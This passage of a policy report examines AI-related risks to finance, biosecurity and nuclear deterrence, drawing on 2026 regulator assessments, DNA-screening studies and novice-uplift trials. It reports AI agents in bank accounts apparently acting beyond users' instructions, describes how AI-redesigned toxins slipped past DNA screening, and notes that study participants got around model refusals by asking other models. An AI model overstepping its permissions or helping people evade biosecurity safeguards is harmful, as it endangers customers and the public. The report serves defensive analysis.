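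The blood service was also better protected because its alarms did not depend on the supplier's system. Claroty's demonstration shows why this matters. If attackers can make a controller display false temperatures, an alarm that relies on the same readings may stay silent while the stock thaws. A separate thermometer can give staff time to move the stock, whether the freezer was attacked or broke down by itself, though it can't keep attackers out.

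## Banks and the financial system

When a bank's computers fail, other banks may not get money they were expecting that day. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, though their ratings did not account for how well banks can recover. Much of what regulators asked of banks in 2026 concerned recovery.

### How one failure reaches other firms

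Suppose bank A owes bank B £50 million today, and B is counting on that money to pay bank C. If A's computers fail in the morning, B has to borrow £50 million at short notice or fail to pay C, even though nobody attacked B or C. Specialised organisations called financial market infrastructures own the networks that carry both these payments and trades in shares and bonds. According to the Bank of England (2026), they handle more than £1 trillion of securities and more than £400 billion of payments in the UK each day.

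Financial firms also borrow from one another for very short periods. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, the borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. *Short-Circuiting Short-Term Funding* (Kahn, Karunamuni and Paddrik, 2026) simulated cyber incidents that stopped important lenders in the American repo market. Outages at certain lenders disrupted more than $100 billion of funding and raised interest rates by more than half a percentage point. An increase of half a point on $100 billion costs borrowers only about $1.4 million a night. The greater danger is probably that some borrowers find no lender and have to sell their bonds quickly.

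Most outages would be much less serious. *Repo market exposed to $100 billion-plus cyber tail risk, OFR warns* describes a study of 137 lenders in which a one-day outage at one lender had little effect in the median case. The damage depends on which lender has the outage, what time of day it starts, and how long it lasts.

Banks can also fail together without owing each other anything, because many rent computing power and software from the same few companies. A fault at one of these suppliers can disrupt many banks at once, much as a CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024.

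Depositors can spread a failure too. A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit. If it has £10 billion of deposits and can raise only £2 billion within a week, it can't pay customers who try to withdraw £3 billion in that time, even if all its loans are sound. Customers who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw first. In most bank runs they fear that the bank has lost their money, but after a cyberattack they might also fear that it no longer has accurate records of their balances.

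### An attack that destroys the records

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), a public list of the most serious risks to the country, includes a cyberattack on a financial infrastructure. In the scenario, as Martin (2026) summarises it in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, attackers overwrite the infrastructure's hard drives, people lose confidence in their balances, and widespread withdrawals threaten the financial system's stability. Restoring the computers could take years.

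An earlier edition of the register, in the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, describes the scenario in more detail. A hostile state or criminal group attacks a single market infrastructure, overwrites its data and encrypts an available backup. The infrastructure's systems stop completely for at least a week and work only partly for a few weeks after that. Recovery could take months, and the permanent loss or corruption of some data is a strong possibility.

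Suppose the attack hits a payment system that carries wages the day before payday. Some wages have already gone out, but the system has lost its record of them. If employers resend every payment, some people get paid twice, and if they wait, others can't pay their rent. Banks can work out what happened by comparing their own records, but they have to do this for millions of payments while customers are asking for their money.

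Other firms would probably disconnect from the damaged infrastructure in the meantime. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* gives two reasons to disconnect: sensitive information sent to a compromised organisation could leak, and further transactions could make it harder to establish who owes what. Disconnecting is sensible for each firm, but it spreads the disruption to customers whose own bank is working normally.

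If attackers destroyed some of a bank's records, customers could start withdrawing money before anyone had lost any. Deposit insurance normally discourages runs by promising to repay customers, up to a limit, if their bank fails. That promise is less reassuring if nobody can prove what a customer's balance was. A bank that still had reliable records could show customers their balances, so whether a run happened would depend partly on how much data the attackers had destroyed and partly on whether customers believed the bank.

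Repaired infrastructure is of little use until the banks that use it trust it, so the disruption continues while each firm that disconnected decides when it is safe to return. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice* calls this decision the "reconnection question" and describes a gradual return, which starts with the technical connections and then restores normal business.

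The register describes a reasonable worst case, not a forecast, and such an attack doesn't require AI. More capable AI makes the scenario more worrying mainly because more groups might be able to carry it out. The 2026 register also includes a scenario in which attackers hit data centres that many organisations share. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the likelihood of the data-centre scenario as 5% to 25% and says that restoring the information could take years.

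### What the regulators said in 2026

Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. On 31 August, he wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the Financial Stability Board (2026), the most immediate concern about frontier AI was its potential effect on cyber risk. CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets* quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

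The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out the evidence in more detail. Bailey is also the governor of the Bank and sits on the committee responsible for the report, so it isn't an independent second opinion. Some of the evidence comes from METR, which tests AI models. In March 2025, METR estimated that the length of the software tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. By early 2026, it estimated that the length was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. The Bank also cites AISI's hacking tests and the large numbers of software flaws that companies have found with AI.

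Nearly all of this evidence is about AI and software in general, not attacks on banks. The Bank acknowledged that AISI's tests had until then used small, undefended networks. The Zero Energy results in December only partly addressed this limitation.

The Bank described three ways the situation could develop.

| Scenario | What happens to attack and defence | Effect on finance |
|---|---|---|
| Best | AI's hacking skills neither grow nor spread quickly, and firms fix flaws in time | Constant repair work and some outages, but manageable |
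| Middle | AI improves and large firms adapt, but smaller suppliers lag behind | One supplier's failure or precautionary shutdown disrupts several institutions |
| Worst | AI improves fast, attackers soon get it, and firms adapt too slowly | Attacks could hit many firms at once and disrupt payments and trading |

Even in the best scenario, banks would have outages, because they would have to install far more updates, and some updates are faulty. If one update in a thousand causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 a month will have an outage about every ten months. At 500 a month, it will have one about every two months, unless it gets better at testing updates.

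The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, said in July that frontier models give attackers an advantage in the short to medium term but will probably strengthen security eventually. Attackers also benefit first in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) adds that the board worried about Europe's dependence on foreign AI companies. A European bank that relied on a foreign AI model for its defence could lose access to it in a political dispute.

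Regulators also credited AI with helping defenders. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists faster discovery of flaws, detection of threats and response to incidents as benefits. For example, an AI system might notice overnight that an employee's account is copying thousands of customer files, and lock the account before anyone on the security team is awake. In July, the Bank of England thought defenders might be able to use frontier AI more easily than attackers for the time being, because developers restrict access to it. But if most banks buy their protection from a few AI companies, those companies become another shared weak point.

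People in the industry were already worried about cyberattacks before the newest models appeared. In the Bank's survey for the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named a cyberattack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% named it the single biggest. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026) describes a survey of 20 market contacts that spring. They did not cite a cyberattack as a top risk, but they thought a successful one could have the most severe consequences.

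### Rebuilding from empty machines

Bailey's letter stressed that firms should be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing on them. Engineers would install an operating system and the bank's programs, then load a copy of its records that the attackers could not reach. Without that copy, the bank would have working computers but no record of its customers' balances.

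How often the bank makes the copy also matters. If it makes one every midnight and the attack comes at four in the afternoon, it has to reconstruct 16 hours of transactions from other sources, such as the records of the banks it paid. Copying more often reduces that work, but recent copies can contain damaged data if attackers have been altering records unnoticed. A careful bank would therefore also keep several older copies.

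The Bank of England is considering whether to expect such rebuilding for the systems that matter most to financial stability. It also mentions an alternative, a separate stand-in system that provides a minimum service while engineers repair the main one. Either would add to coping capacity by shortening the time customers go without service.

Such preparations are expensive, and the losses they prevent are rare. The UK government's *The value of resilience* cites KPMG's modelling of ransomware attacks, in which criminals disable a firm's systems and demand payment. A severe loss, expected in about one in a hundred cases, exceeds £230 million for a medium-sized financial firm and approaches £466 million for a large one. In many years a firm has no significant losses, so managers who delay spending on recovery will usually appear to have been right.

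Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an insurer covers 100 medium-sized firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing £230 million. It would expect an average of one claim a year, which it could cover by charging each firm £2.3 million annually. If one attack on a shared supplier hit all 100 firms, the claims would come to £23 billion, or 100 years of premiums. FDD (2026), an American think tank, argues that private insurers can't spread losses that arrive together, and that AI has made the problem worse. It favours government reinsurance, with the state covering part of the largest losses. Taxpayers would then bear some of the cost of weak security at banks and their suppliers.

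### AI agents in customers' accounts

An AI system can also move money wrongly without any attacker. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that large American banks had detected AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' authorisation. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, which breaks most banks' rules. In other cases, agents called customer service lines or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

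The sources for this were anonymous, and the word "appeared" matters because many banks can't tell whether a customer asked for what an agent is doing. Some of the apparently independent actions may have been ordinary requests. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson denied having seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* quotes Mills as saying that in many cases customers had simply handed over a username or password. Neither account describes large losses.

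Uncertainty about who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes creates a problem for customers. Suppose a woman asks her agent to pay a £120 electricity bill, and it pays £1,200. The bank sees a correct password and a normal payment. It may refuse a refund because she broke the bank's rules by sharing her password with the agent, and the agent's maker may say her instruction was unclear. The Bank of England lists liability, fraud detection and the handling of disputed payments among the questions such agents raise.

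Banks can reduce this danger quickly. Several have restricted outside agents, and most already allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. Limiting the agent to read-only access would have prevented the £1,200 payment. It would also make agents less useful, and customers who want their bills paid may keep sharing their passwords. Banks will therefore probably have to offer a safer way to let agents pay.

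If AI agents get permission to move money, many small decisions could add up to a bank run. A bank with £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion available for withdrawals might have a million customers with £10,000 each. If a quarter of them had told their agents to move their savings at the first sign of trouble, £2.5 billion could leave within minutes of a false rumour, more than the bank could pay. People moving their own money would take longer, and many would not bother, which would give the bank time to answer the rumour. Nobody has reported a run caused by agents. A well-designed agent might check the rumour first, or leave the money in place because deposit insurance covers it.

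### When similar models sell together

Traders could react in the same way at the same time. Suppose ten funds each own £1 billion of the same bond, and buyers can absorb £2 billion of sales a day without a large fall in price. If the funds judge bad news differently and only two of them sell, the price should not fall much. If all ten rely on similar AI models and reach the same judgement, they may try to sell £10 billion at once. The falling price may then force other investors to sell, especially those who bought with borrowed money. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's November assessment examined this danger for both payments and trading.

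Evidence from the market for British government bonds shows how much speed matters. In autumn 2022, pension funds and insurers sold so many bonds in one week that the market stopped working properly and the Bank of England had to intervene. According to the Bank's July report, hedge funds sold about twice as many in spring 2026, but over a month, and the market kept working. In money terms, the 2022 sales were therefore about twice as fast. Speed wasn't the only difference, however. In 2026 there were also more willing buyers, and pension funds held larger reserves.

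AI didn't cause either episode, so they show only what could happen if AI made many investors sell faster. The Bank of England found that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, programming help and surveillance, and don't let them trade on their own, partly because firms find it hard to predict what the models will do when markets change. Funds also have different aims and limits, so two funds could use the same model and still make opposite trades. Investors also imitate one another without AI. The Bank says a small number of hedge funds already follow similar strategies with borrowed money.

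The Bank and other central banks are trying to get better evidence through Project Logos, in which language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The simulation could show whether the models tend to sell together, and perhaps whether giving them different instructions is enough to prevent it. If firms start to rely on similar models, they might be reluctant to switch, because a fund that gives up the best available model could lose money to its competitors.

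### The money invested in AI

Investors are also exposed to AI companies. In June 2026, these companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The companies in the index account for about half the value of the world's shares. A saver with £100,000 in a fund that tracks the world market therefore had roughly £25,000 in AI companies, perhaps without having chosen to invest in AI.

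Lenders' exposure is growing too. In November, the Bank of England estimated that the largest technology companies building data centres would more than double their AI-related bond sales this year, to over $305 billion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put these companies' total debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. Some of the commitments don't appear on the companies' balance sheets, which makes it harder for lenders to know how much they could lose.

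In July, the Bank of England tested what would happen if investors lost faith in AI's profits. It assumed that American shares fell by 45% over six quarters and that companies had to pay much more to borrow. In this scenario, UK output fell by 2.2 percentage points, but UK banks had withstood shocks of that size in the Bank's earlier stress tests. But the Bank assumed that government bond markets would keep working, and it said the consequences could be more serious if they didn't.

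Attacks become easier as AI improves, but investors in AI companies would lose most if AI improved less than they expect, or if customers were slower to start paying for it. Better AI can still hurt other investments. Early in 2026, advances in AI led investors to doubt the prospects of software companies, which gave their lenders reason to worry too.

In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq, an American stock exchange with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in market value. Prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the effect on other markets was limited.

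### No systemic failure so far

The official assessments of 2026 describe no system-wide financial failure caused by AI. The summary of the November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says the UK financial system has been resilient. American regulators had earlier found that no cyber incident of any kind had yet caused major disruption to financial stability, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, but that finding predates the strongest models of 2026.

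This is reassuring about ordinary incidents but is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the chance of a systemic failure were 2% a year, there would be an 82% chance of no such failure in ten years. The past is also a less reliable guide if the risk is rising, as the Bank of England believes. It said in November that more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber risk a more prominent threat, and that reliance on common technologies and providers was making financial firms more interconnected.

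## Biology and the screening of DNA orders

A central bank can often make a loan to keep one bank's trouble from spreading through payments and contracts, but nobody can quickly stop an epidemic that spreads from person to person. AI could make a deliberate epidemic more likely by teaching people skills they lack, or by helping them obtain material that suppliers would refuse to sell. This is partly why the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of their list.

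### How companies check orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies. They submit a sequence, written in the four letters of the genetic code, and receive the molecule within days. Cells use a stretch of DNA as instructions for making a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Most orders are for ordinary research, but some sequences encode toxins or parts of dangerous germs, so careful companies check both the sequence and the customer.

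IFP, an American think tank, considers DNA orders the most promising place to stop misuse, because they show who is ordering what. A design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. Yet by IFP's count, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis.

Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary effort. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, write that in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, now has more than 40 members in 10 countries, and its members follow common screening rules.

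Screening software usually compares an order with a database of known sequences and, as *Beyond sequence similarity* explains, flags it if the closest match is a sequence of concern. This works like a plagiarism checker, which can recognise a copied paragraph even if a few words have changed. AI design tools can do the equivalent of paraphrasing the whole paragraph, by proposing a different chain of amino acids that should fold into much the same shape, and the software may then miss the match.

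Companies can't solve this simply by flagging every order that vaguely resembles a dangerous sequence. If a company receives 10,000 harmless orders a month and wrongly flags 1% of them, its staff have 100 to examine. At 5% they have 500, and customers with urgent research may go to a less careful supplier.

### The weakness Microsoft found

In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working only on a computer, used openly available AI tools to generate thousands of rewritten versions of the poison ricin. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the sequences through their screening software, which failed to flag them.

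The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of rewritten versions at more than 75,000. Before the repair, the four screening tools differed greatly, and some flagged very few of the versions most likely to work. After it, the tools caught 97% of those versions on average, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

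The remaining 3% matters less if companies investigate the orders they flag. Suppose the software misses 3% of such sequences at random. Someone who orders ten has a 26% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.97¹⁰), but will almost certainly have at least one flagged. The buyer may still succeed if the company only cancels the flagged orders, but probably won't if it investigates the customer and reports the attempt.

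It is also unclear how many of the missed proteins would have been dangerous, because the researchers only predicted their shapes and did not make them. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that the design tools may not yet be able to produce proteins that both work and evade the improved software.

The researchers handled the discovery like a software flaw. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. The team told the wider industry in July 2024, about nine months after the discovery, and published in *Science* in October 2025. They spent much of the delay deciding what to reveal. IBBIS, a non-profit, now holds the most sensitive data and code and reviews requests to see them. Defenders had an adaptation buffer only because the people who first found the weakness wanted to repair it.

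*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the four repaired tools on short pieces of the rewritten sequences, which are harder to detect than whole ones. Two tools reliably detected pieces as short as 50 letters, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. But the paper warns that such software will stop working if AI learns to design functional proteins with little resemblance to natural ones. Software that predicts what a protein does without relying on that resemblance is not yet ready for use.

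Nobody knows how long that will take, and expert judgements about biological AI have quickly gone out of date. In April 2025, the US National Academies said that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. As *ADAPT* recounts, researchers published the first working AI-generated genomes five months later. The genomes were for viruses that infect bacteria, not people, and were similar enough to natural ones for existing software to detect them. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience would like to repeat the Microsoft study every six months. He pointed out in 2025 that the design tools it tested were already two years old.

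### What novices achieved with AI

A dangerous DNA sequence is of little use to someone without laboratory skills, but language models answer questions about laboratory work very well. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Models also help beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological experience written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The participants were about four times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone. With the models, they also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not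 getting all the help the models could give.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, with safety training but no technical guidance.

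The five tasks used harmless materials but resembled stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measure genetic material. The main outcome measured was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
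|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models therefore did not measurably help people complete the whole sequence, but they did help somewhat along the way. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no benefit.

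Only nine people completed the central tasks, so the trial provides little evidence about whether models help with them. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A much larger effect is less likely, because the trial would have had a good chance of detecting it.

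The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. In other ways it may understate the danger, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and use newer models than those in the trial, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

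### Why good answers don't guarantee success

Experts usually write the test questions and include the relevant details, but a novice at the bench may not know which details matter or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right ones about as often.

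Some of the skill is also hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by sight or keeping a sample free of contamination. Participants with and without access to language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, those with access became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing something.

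Mistakes also matter more in a sequence of tasks than on a test. Someone who answers 40% of the questions correctly scores 40%, but someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three necessary tasks completes all three only 6% of the time (0.4³). Modest help with each task can therefore make a large difference overall. If a better model raised each chance to 50%, the chance of completing all three would double to about 12%.

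Newer technology may narrow the gap between knowledge and practice. Hong and colleagues mention AI systems built for biology that make fewer errors with sequences and protocols, and tools that automate laboratory work. A robot that handles liquids would remove some of the difficulty that held the novices back.

Even large gains in skill might not increase the danger in proportion, because an attack also requires a motive and the right materials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood.

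### Safeguards in the AI models

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous biological requests. Some also add classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block suspicious ones. Developers also test models before release. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 was notably helpful to novices on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. This result contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3.

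Despite these safeguards, nearly 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information. They had several companies' models to choose from, so if one refused, they could ask another. Developers also face a dilemma, because vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions an attacker would. The laboratory trial did not test how well classifiers work, since its participants used models with the classifiers switched off.

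Safeguards in chatbots also don't cover specialised protein design tools, many of which anyone can download. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports signs that some developers and governments are restricting access, but says work on open biological AI continues. Wittmann doubts that controls on the models can provide most of the protection, because the same protein design skills can be used for medicine or to cause harm. He favours several lines of defence in the wider system, including checks on DNA orders.

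### Who has to screen

Until recently, governments mostly left those checks to the companies. The rules are now becoming stricter, at different speeds.

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to screen |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists |
| European Union | Law proposed in December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU, with penalties of up to 5% of global revenue |
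| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary |

The American policy replaces promises with tests. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the standards agency NIST will verify screening systems, where the government previously relied mainly on suppliers' own statements. Suppliers will have to screen orders of 50 letters or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

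The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can still skip the checks and save money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticisms from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, apply only to new machines. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

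A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require every supplier that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits and simulated attacks, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so such a law would also affect foreign suppliers that want American customers.

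Unusually, much of the industry wants to be regulated. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Under mandatory screening, careful manufacturers would no longer have to compete with firms that save money by skipping checks. The AI companies may also prefer a rule that puts the main burden on DNA manufacturers. These motives don't make the proposal a bad one, because the supplier pays for screening but an epidemic would harm people everywhere, including those who have never used AI.

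Some gaps would probably remain even if the rules worked well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would be a large improvement, but up to a fifth of suppliers might still not screen both.

### Quick fixes and slow ones

Like other software, screening tools can get an update within days or weeks. Almost every other protection against a biological attack takes longer.

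| Repair | Time taken |
|---|---|
| First fix to the major screening platforms | One to two weeks |
| Informing the wider industry of the weakness | About nine months |
| First authorised COVID-19 vaccine, from publication of the virus's genome | Nearly 11 months |
| American screening policy, from the order that demanded it to full force | About 29 months |

The COVID-19 vaccine was developed exceptionally fast, but most people got a dose much later. Countries also need tests, protective equipment and stocks of medicine, which they can't produce in a week. An epidemic keeps growing during the months this takes, whereas a company with a software flaw can at least disconnect the affected computer.

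AI should also help defenders. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats. Horvitz says AI-powered protein design is already leading to new vaccines and treatments. The NTI survey describes a research centre in Shanghai that does AI-driven drug design, laboratory studies and animal studies in one place, so that researchers can test and improve designs faster. This is evidence of faster early research, but it doesn't yet show that the response to an epidemic would be faster.

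Faster vaccine design would have saved little time in 2020. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the genome was published, and nearly all the remaining time went into testing, manufacturing and approval. AI could make a bigger difference by helping to design vaccines for diseases where design is hard, or by speeding up manufacturing and clinical trials.

Earlier detection could help more. If infections double every five days, an outbreak that health officials notice at 1,600 infections had only 400 ten days earlier. AI might find the first signs in hospital records or sewage samples, but only where someone collects the data and can act on a warning. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose failures in existing monitoring systems and proposes systems that are always ready.

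Gronvall, too, considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an attacker started the next pandemic or it arose naturally.

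## Nuclear deterrence and decisions in a crisis

Little could be done to limit the harm after a large nuclear war, whereas vaccines and hospitals can limit the harm from an epidemic. Safety therefore depends almost entirely on nobody starting such a war. Fallout and failed harvests would also harm countries without nuclear weapons. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked national security among the three most vulnerable sectors. In the nuclear case, however, the evidence is mostly arguments and simulations, with very little observed harm.

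A nuclear-armed country deters attack mainly through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear missiles and an enemy destroys 290 without warning. The remaining ten could still destroy ten of the enemy's cities, so the attack would be ruinous for the enemy too. If the enemy could destroy all 300, or destroy 290 and shoot down the rest, the threat of retaliation would not deter it. A country's safety depends more on how many of its weapons would survive an attack than on how many it owns.

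### How AI could help an attacker

On the podcast 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to prevent retaliation. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works underwater, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar with other faint signals, such as the way a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field.

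Combining sensors reduces false alarms because different sensors rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a navy divides the ocean into a million patches, and its sonar wrongly reports a submarine in 1% of the empty ones. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, too many to check. If a magnetic detector has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the sonar's, only about 100 empty patches set off both. But checking only the patches that set off both sensors also misses more submarines. If each sensor detects 90% of submarines, only 81% set off both.

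Russia and China keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. An AI system trained on photographs of these trucks could search satellite images much faster than human analysts. Even a rough location would help an attacker, who could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. If a truck could be anywhere within 1,000 square kilometres and each warhead can destroy trucks across 50 square kilometres, the attacker needs 20 warheads. If AI narrows the area to 100 square kilometres, the attacker needs two.

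Missile defence is difficult because most land-based missiles would take less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and can release decoys along with their warheads. AI could help defenders track the warheads and tell them from the decoys. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that an attacker with a working missile defence may not need to destroy every enemy weapon in a first strike. A defence that stops 90% of missiles would let through about 30 out of 300. If only ten missiles survived the first strike, the same defence would have about a 35% chance of stopping them all (0.9¹⁰).

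The worry is older than today's AI models. In 2017, Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that new technology was already making it harder for countries to hide and protect their arsenals. They advised the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and to avoid reducing its own arsenal. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged them in an exchange titled *New Era or New Error?* (2018). More recently, Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical for one country to develop and deploy, on a large scale, better detection, missile defences and more precise missiles.

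### Why hiding may still work

To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find all of a country's nuclear forces at once. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is about 60%. At 99% each, it is about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of devastating retaliation.

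These figures assume that finding one submarine doesn't make it easier to find the others. If they all had the same noisy pump, an enemy that learned to detect one might be able to find them all. The United States reduces this danger by also keeping nuclear weapons in silos and on bombers, whereas Britain relies on submarines alone.

Countries can also make the search harder by playing recordings of submarines underwater, building decoy trucks or hanging netting over roads. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimates that tracking missile trucks with space radar would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. AI might help with hiding too. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to use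 AI for deception.

Submarine specialists are the most confident that deterrence will last. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects American, Russian and Chinese submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. He argues that new sensors will protect submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and he considers that improvement incremental.

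Such forecasts could fail if AI greatly speeds up research, since countries would have less time to develop countermeasures. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a country with a large technological lead could probably destroy a rival's arsenal, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk. This seems plausible, partly because nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets without appearing to start a war.

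Some countries are more vulnerable than others. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* says that China keeps only one of its six missile submarines on patrol at a time, and they are far noisier than American or Russian ones. A sonar improvement too small to threaten American submarines could therefore matter to China, which relies heavily on truck-mounted missiles.

### Why fear alone can matter

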